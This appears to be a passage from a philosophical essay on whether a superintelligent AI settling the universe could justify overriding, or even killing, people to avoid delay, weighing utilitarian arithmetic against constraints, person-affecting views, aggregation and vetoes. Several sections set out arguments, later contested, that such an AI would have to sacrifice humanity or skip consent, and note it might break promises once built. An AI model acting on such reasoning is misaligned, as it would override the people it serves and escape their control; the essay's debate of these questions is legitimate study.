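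The size of the refusers' region matters to both sides. If it covered the whole Milky Way, the nearest large galaxy open to people who wanted to settle space would be Andromeda. But the night sky would stay as it is for a long time. Even at nearly light speed, probes would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and light from anything they did there would take another 2.5 million years to return. If the region covered only the solar system, the refusers might see changes around the nearest star in less than nine years.

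This would satisfy people who want to be left alone, but not people who think settlement is wrong wherever it happens. Children born in the region might want to leave, so the refusers' rules would have to let them.

The border also needs guarding, because by the time anyone noticed an intruder's factories, it might be too late to remove them. Forethought's guardians could stop intruders at their home star and would otherwise let every community govern itself. However, they would need to watch every community, including the refusers, that might build something that could destroy its neighbours. Forethought accepts that this surveillance conflicts with some people's ideas of freedom and privacy, and those people may be the most likely to refuse.

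## Whether the loss can justify overriding people

A year's delay loses the AI one part in 5 billion of what it could have had. That is about three galaxies or, on Bostrom's assumptions about computers, about 10⁴⁵ possible lives. All three descriptions are accurate, but the loss sounds negligible when stated as a fraction and like the worst thing anyone could do when stated in lives.

### A small fraction or a huge number

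If value is linear, the fraction of galaxies lost is the number lost divided by a fixed total, so both measures rank any two delays in the same order. The choice between them matters only when the AI weighs a delay against something else. If the alternative is a risk of losing everything, the total cancels out and only the fraction matters. But killing the 8 billion people now alive is a harm of the same size however many galaxies there are, so the AI needs the number to weigh a delay against it.

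In a passage that Häggström quotes, Bostrom suggested keeping the Milky Way as a reserve for people and said the AI would still achieve a good nearly as great "in fractional terms". He accepted that if only the best available action is permissible, the reserve is impermissible, so anyone who prefers it doesn't put acting permissibly above everything else. Bostrom thought such a person could still give morality great weight. But if an AI that may do only what is permissible believed in hedonistic consequentialism, it would have to refuse people the reserve, however small a fraction it was.

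Häggström doubts that the preference is consistent with giving morality much weight. He thinks the galaxies outside the reserve are irrelevant to the choice because they are the same either way. He imagines a reserve with 10²⁴ thriving beings where 10⁴⁵ even happier ones could have lived. Excusing this loss as a small fraction of the total might be like excusing a murder because more than 7 billion other people are still alive. He admits that he shares Bostrom's preference and might be misled by the fractional argument himself.

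The murder comparison works only if failing to create someone is like killing them. A murder is just as wrong in a crowded world because the victim's complaint doesn't shrink as the population grows. The 10⁴⁵ beings would never exist, so it is unclear who would complain. In Häggström's example, the AI has established that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, and on that theory the lack of a victim makes no difference. His objection is much weaker without that assumption.

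One commenter on *Superintelligence 24* (KatjaGrace, 2015), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gave three reasons for keeping the reserve. Nobody can be sure that the whole project has got morality right. The universe may be infinite, in which case adding a finite amount of good may not change the total. And people may be more likely to build a good AI if they expect it to leave them something.

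The point about infinity proves too much because, as another commenter noticed, it would mean that no finite action matters, including killing everyone. The bargaining argument is better, and it applies to delay as well. Waiting a century loses one part in 55 million, so a promise to wait is worth making if it makes people even slightly more likely to build the AI and let it launch. However, an AI that cared only about results would have no reason to keep the promise once people had built it, so the bargain works only with an AI that would keep its word anyway.

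A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* doubted that slight concern for people would make an AI give up a billionth of its resources, and compared the AI to a shopper. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI that slightly likes people but would rather have another galaxy would take the galaxy every time.

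Greenblatt thought people already show the kind of concern he had in mind, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another commenter thought it very unlikely that a superintelligence would be so insensitive to scale, because that insensitivity would make it worse at many other things. A further objection was that the AI might care just as much about a vast number of other things, and if a billion causes each deserved a billionth of its resources, they would use up all of them.

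Both sides were predicting what an AI would want. A permissibility constraint instead limits what the AI may do to get what it wants. A shopper who won't steal peaches, for example, isn't comparing the value of honesty with the value of fruit. But most people think stealing would be all right in some emergencies, so the size of the loss may still matter.

Putting a limit on value doesn't avoid the problem of huge numbers. Suppose value rises with resources R according to:

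value = R ÷ (R + K)

Value then approaches 1 but never reaches it, and K is the amount of resources that gives half the maximum value. If K is the Milky Way's starlight, about 10⁻⁹ of all the light within reach, a small loss matters a billion times less than under linear value. A year's delay loses only 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the maximum. But the lives of everyone on Earth count toward the same total, so they also matter a billion times less. The ratio between the two losses is unchanged, so the AI would still sacrifice people to gain galaxies.

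A limit on value does help if killing someone is a wrong with a fixed weight, separate from the total. Under bounded value, settling the universe can never be worth more than 1, so a serious enough wrong would always outweigh it, whereas under linear value a big enough universe could outweigh any such wrong.

### Consent in a tenth of an attosecond

The astronomical sacrifice dilemma applies these huge numbers to people directly. Suppose people build a superintelligence that does what they tell it, and they tell it to create as much value as possible with the energy of the reachable universe. Keeping people alive on Earth uses resources that could speed up settlement. By Bostrom's estimate of 10²⁹ lives a second, the delay that loses as many lives as killing everyone is:

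8 × 10⁹ people ÷ 10²⁹ lives per second = 8 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds

This is about a tenth of an attosecond, and an attosecond is a billionth of a billionth of a second. Nobody can agree to anything that quickly, so the AI couldn't wait for people to consent, even to uploading that would save their lives.

The arithmetic is right, and even without simulated people the delay is too short for anyone to answer. Bostrom's figure of 10¹³ biological lives a second gives a delay of 0.8 milliseconds. But the AI may gain nothing by not asking. Light travels only 0.03 nanometres in a tenth of an attosecond, less than the width of a hydrogen atom, so the AI couldn't act on a decision in that time either. The loss depends on when the probes leave, and people can debate while the AI prepares the probes.

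Even an AI that accepted the count of lives would be foolish to hurry like this. By that count, a one-second pause to check the probes' navigation is as bad as killing all of humanity more than ten billion billion times. Yet the pause loses only a fraction of the total, 6 × 10⁻¹⁸, so even a tiny gain in safety would justify it.

Another objection is that if the AI sacrifices this generation for a larger one, it should then sacrifice that one for a still larger one, and so on, so nobody ever enjoys the result. But the reachable universe is finite, so the sacrifices would have to end eventually. That answers the paradox, though the first generation would still have been sacrificed.

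The AI faces a real dilemma if it is confident of success and killing people would bring the launch forward. If keeping everyone alive delays the launch by a month, the top of Greenblatt's likely range, the AI loses 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total, or about 7 × 10⁴³ simulated lives. It would therefore gain about 10³⁴ possible lives for each person it killed.

### When waiting itself would be wrong

Total utilitarianism holds that an action is right only if no alternative would produce more total well-being. An AI that was sure of this theory and of its own calculations would have to make that trade. Respect for people would not by itself justify waiting for their consent. Waiting would be permissible only if each year of delay raised the chance of success by at least one part in 5 billion, enough to offset the loss from that delay.

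While the AI has serious doubts, that requirement is easy to satisfy. Bostrom reduces the utilitarian's task to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" But the AI would be asking people only to check its work. Once their answers could no longer improve its plans, asking them would become wrong, and so would sparing Earth.

Some philosophers have tried to give the far future great weight without accepting utilitarianism. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. Thornley explains in *Summary*, a guide to the main paper on the subject, that the view has two versions, one about how good our actions are and one about what we should do. The second doesn't follow from the first, because the best action might be one we have no duty, or no right, to perform.

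In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill connect the two with a principle about high stakes. It says that we ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, there are "no serious side-constraints", and our personal prerogatives (permissions to favour our own lives and projects) are comparatively minor. *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* quotes the principle in full and calls it extremely modest.

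The AI would probably satisfy two of these conditions, since the stakes are extremely high and it may have no private life to protect. But the principle doesn't apply if going ahead without people's agreement would break a serious side-constraint, and whether it would is what is in dispute. So the principle can't justify overriding people.

According to Mogensen in *Staking Our Future*, an earlier, stronger version held that constraints and prerogatives tend to be insignificant in comparison when the stakes are high. That version could justify overriding people, but only by assuming that their protections are outweighed when enough is at stake. Anyone who thinks people have rights against the AI would want an argument for that assumption.

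### Rules that no number can outweigh

Under an absolute constraint, the size of the loss is irrelevant. If killing innocent people is always wrong, the AI may not kill one person to gain a galaxy, or even all 20 billion.

Absolute rules are hard to apply to risk. Almost anything the AI does has some chance of killing somebody, so a rule against every such risk would forbid almost everything. A rule that ignores risks below a fixed probability doesn't work either. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) imagine a button whose chance of killing one person is just below the limit, so the rule lets you press it for some small benefit. If you then learned that it had the same chance of killing a million people, you would surely have to reconsider.

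Their main argument is that even rules with exceptions seem to require us to do almost nothing. It relies on the common beliefs that doing harm is worse than allowing an equal harm, and that our reasons against harming people are stronger than our reasons to benefit them. Suppose you can roll a pair of magic dice. A low total saves a life, a high total kills someone, and you get a dollar either way. Most people who hold these beliefs would say you shouldn't roll.

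But MacAskill and Mogensen argue that driving to the supermarket is much the same. You hold up other drivers for a moment, which can change when somebody conceives a child and therefore which child is born. That child affects other people's lives, and over generations your trip causes many fatal accidents and prevents many others. If you shouldn't roll the dice, it seems you should stay at home and sit still.

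Launching probes to billions of galaxies would be the biggest gamble ever taken. The AI would help cause everything its settlers ever did, including any murders they committed, whereas by waiting it would only allow some galaxies to go unused. If, as is commonly believed, taking great risks and causing harm are harder to justify than allowing a loss, the launch needs a special justification even before anyone objects to it.

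MacAskill and Mogensen think paralysis is absurd, so some part of the usual view must be given up. They prefer to allow actions that aim to improve the very long-term future, since the expected benefits of these actions are on the same scale as the unforeseeable harms. This would require everything you do to serve that aim. An AI built to settle the universe well could accept this requirement more easily than a person, so the paralysis argument need not stop it from launching.

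That deals with harms nobody can foresee, but it doesn't permit the AI to harm particular people in its way. In a case by the philosopher Philippa Foot, which MacAskill and Mogensen discuss, you are driving to save five people from the tide, and the only route is a narrow path with someone on it. Most people think you may not run that person over. Yet the five are real people who will otherwise drown, so their claim on you is stronger than that of people who don't exist yet.

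An AI might argue that everyone's prospects would improve if it were free to override whoever stood in the way. MacAskill and Mogensen consider an ambulance whose on-board AI makes it impossible to stop for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to the deaths of a greater number of patients inside. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance improves everybody's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong for the town to use it, even if the law requires every vehicle to drive itself. Under that law, nobody could accuse the town of using a machine to do what a human driver isn't allowed to do.

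If they are right, people keep their protection when a machine makes the decision. The case would look different if every pedestrian had actually agreed to the ambulance.

The AI also couldn't excuse itself by saying that a less scrupulous AI would take Earth apart anyway. In another of MacAskill and Mogensen's cases, a dictator wants to buy weapons from you and will get them from a competitor if you refuse. They think you should still refuse.

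### Whether possible people count

Many people who believe in constraints don't consider them absolute. On a view called threshold deontology, a constraint holds until enough is at stake. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* gives the usual contrast. It seems wrong to take one person's organs to save three others, but permissible to kill one person to save billions, because the benefit is so much larger than the harm.

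Suppose the threshold is a billion lives saved for each person killed. The table shows what the AI would gain if killing everyone on Earth let it start a month sooner. The figure for biological people assumes 10¹⁰ people around each star for 50 billion years.

| Who counts towards the threshold | Lives gained for each person killed | How little a possible life must count for the constraint to hold |
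|---|---|---|
| Possible simulated people | 10³⁴ | Less than 10⁻²⁵ of an existing life |
| Possible biological people | 10¹⁹ | Less than 10⁻¹⁰ of an existing life |
| Only people who already exist | 0 | Holds in any case |

Whether the loss can justify overriding people depends almost entirely on whether possible people count towards the threshold at all. Someone who thought a possible person mattered only a millionth as much as an existing one would still reach the same verdict as a total utilitarian. So would an AI that saw a one in a trillion chance that possible people count fully, if it simply multiplied the gain by that probability. But the AI might also see some chance that the constraint is absolute, and there is no obvious number to multiply that chance by.

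There is a good reason to leave out the possible inhabitants of a lost galaxy. In the usual example, billions of existing people will die unless somebody acts. These possible people won't die, and they won't miss being alive. Hardly anyone thinks you may kill a stranger so that other people can have more children, although killing one person to save many is at least debatable. Someone can consistently think that an empty galaxy is a terrible waste and still deny that anybody may kill to prevent it.

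Person-affecting views support the same answer. Bostrom explains in a note that almost any important action changes which people come to exist, so there are usually no future people whom it makes better or worse off. On these views, a change in who exists gives no general moral reason to act, so the AI couldn't justify overriding people for the sake of lives that would otherwise never begin. It might still have a case for overriding some people to save others now alive, for example if a minority blocked its medicine as well as its probes.

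But strict person-affecting views have trouble with a case of Parfit's. If we use up the environment, the people born later will be different from those who would have been born if we had conserved it, and they will have mediocre lives. The choice makes none of them worse off, since they would not otherwise have existed, yet it seems wrong. A weaker version of the view allows one future to be better than another even if nobody in it is better off. On that version possible people count for something, and there are so many of them that almost any weight given to each would make the loss large.

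Extinction also makes it hard to leave possible people out entirely. Suppose killing one person were the only way to stop everyone alive from becoming infertile. Someone who thought the killing permissible partly because future generations would otherwise never be born would be counting possible people towards the threshold.

The threshold could also be a fraction of everything attainable. If the AI could break a constraint only to prevent a loss of more than 1%, no delay shorter than about 55 million years would justify breaking one, but a permanent refusal to let it leave the Local Group would do so immediately. This fits the intuition that a century of debate is not an emergency, but Häggström's objection applies again. The larger the universe, the more lives the AI would have to give up before it could act, and it is hard to see why the existence of distant galaxies should raise that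 number.

### Claims too small to add up

Adding up small claims can be a mistake. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, describes a driverless train heading for an unconscious man. A bystander can stop it, but this will make everyone on board late. It seems wrong to let the man die to spare the passengers a delay, however many of them there are.

Some theories never add people's claims together. They compare the claims one at a time and usually favour whoever has the strongest. Others add claims that are similarly serious, so saving ten people from quadriplegia could come before saving one person from death.

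Curran argues that most attempts to improve the far future do badly on both kinds of theory. In one example, a donation would halve a one in a million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country, saving 50 lives on average. The same money could instead save ten patients who would otherwise certainly die. The donation would raise each person's chance of survival by only one in 2 million, so the patients have far stronger claims. Heikkinen likewise concludes that strong longtermists have to defend adding up claims without restriction.

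The implications for a superintelligent AI are less clear. The claims in Curran's examples are weak because we are bad at influencing the far future, but the AI might be good at it. If it waits a year, everyone who would have lived in the three lost galaxies loses an entire life, which gives them a substantial claim if they have claims at all.

But nobody can say in advance who they are. If each possible person could have ended up in any galaxy, a year's delay lowers each one's chance of ever living by only 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The average person alive today runs the same risk of dying every three quarters of a second. A claim that small is too weak to count against anyone's claim not to be killed. Curran finds that the far future gets lower priority whether we consider each person's chances beforehand or the outcome for whoever turns out to be affected. For a reliable AI, the two approaches could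 give opposite answers.

Curran also sets aside the problem that our choices affect who will exist. In a related chapter, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she assumes the size of the future population is fixed. Settling galaxies would mainly change how many people there are, so her argument leaves open whether people who might never exist have any claims.

In the same chapter, Curran describes a city of 10 million with a 0.05% risk of a volcanic eruption that would kill everyone. Removing the danger would save 5,000 lives on average, but a theory that refuses to add up claims seems to favour spending the money on a single patient in another city. She agrees that this is hard to accept. She suggests judging disaster prevention as a whole programme, because a programme that covers many such risks can be expected to save lives eventually. That wouldn't help much with settling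 the universe, which happens only once.

The refusal also works against people who object to settlement. If 8 billion people mildly dislike the thought of probes in distant galaxies, the AI must not add up their dislike to outweigh one person's claim to stay alive.

### How far a veto reaches

Suppose one person tells the AI not to kill her, and another tells it not to let anyone settle a galaxy 10 billion light years away. These refusals may not bind the AI equally.

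Contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, gives one reason to treat them differently. It holds that an action is right if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. As Curran explains, people may reject a principle only because of what it does to them, not because they think it makes the world worse. Anyone could reject a principle that let the AI kill them. The effect of a distant settlement on someone on Earth is much less clear. In the standard model of cosmology, seven eighths of the reachable galaxies are too far away for anything the AI did there ever to affect us.

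A veto over distant galaxies would also give each person power over everyone else's plans. If all 8 billion people had a veto, a single refusal could stop everyone who wanted to leave from ever going.

One commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagined a planet where the conventional moral view is that the best future is for everyone, including the children, to die and become paperclips. The inhabitants wouldn't accept paperclips somewhere else instead, just as people wouldn't agree to be killed in return for a utopia elsewhere. The commenter predicted that many humans would demand violent intervention. If those humans would be right, it is probably because of the children. We seem to have a duty to respect an adult's wishes about her own body that doesn't extend to her wishes about someone else's.

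There are also good arguments for treating the two refusals alike. Bostrom calls the usable energy of the universe "our great common endowment". If it belongs to everyone, the AI wrongs the owners by taking it without permission, even if they never notice. A burglar who takes a painting from an attic you never visit has still robbed you. Settlement is also irreversible, and people may care about having the last say over such a decision even if it never affects their lives.

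Some people would object on behalf of others. A woman might fear that the colonies will be full of suffering, and it seems wrong to dismiss her objection just because she wouldn't be the one to suffer. A contractualist can answer that the complaint belongs to the settlers who would suffer, and that the AI must take it seriously even if nobody on Earth raises it. This is a good answer, but it makes the force of her objection depend on whether she is right about the suffering. If she is, the AI must not go ahead, but her sincerity alone doesn't give her a veto.

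Common ownership doesn't clearly support a veto either. When joint owners of a house disagree about its use, a court can often divide it or order a sale, and one owner usually can't insist that it stay empty for ever. People who want to settle the universe would own it as much as those who don't. It is also doubtful that humanity owns galaxies nobody has visited, some of which may already have inhabitants.

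These arguments give people a strong claim to be consulted about distant galaxies and to share in deciding what happens to them. But they don't make settling a galaxy over someone's objection as wrong as killing that person. The difference is smaller closer to Earth, where settlers could come back, change the night sky, or use up resources that people on Earth might want.

A veto could therefore cover only the region from which something could ever return to Earth. If people permanently closed that whole region but let probes pass through, the AI would lose an eighth of the reachable galaxies, as many as it would lose by waiting about 700 million years. Under an unlimited veto, it could lose almost everything. Even the limited veto may cover too much, because anything returning from near the region's edge would take longer than the present age of the universe to reach Earth.
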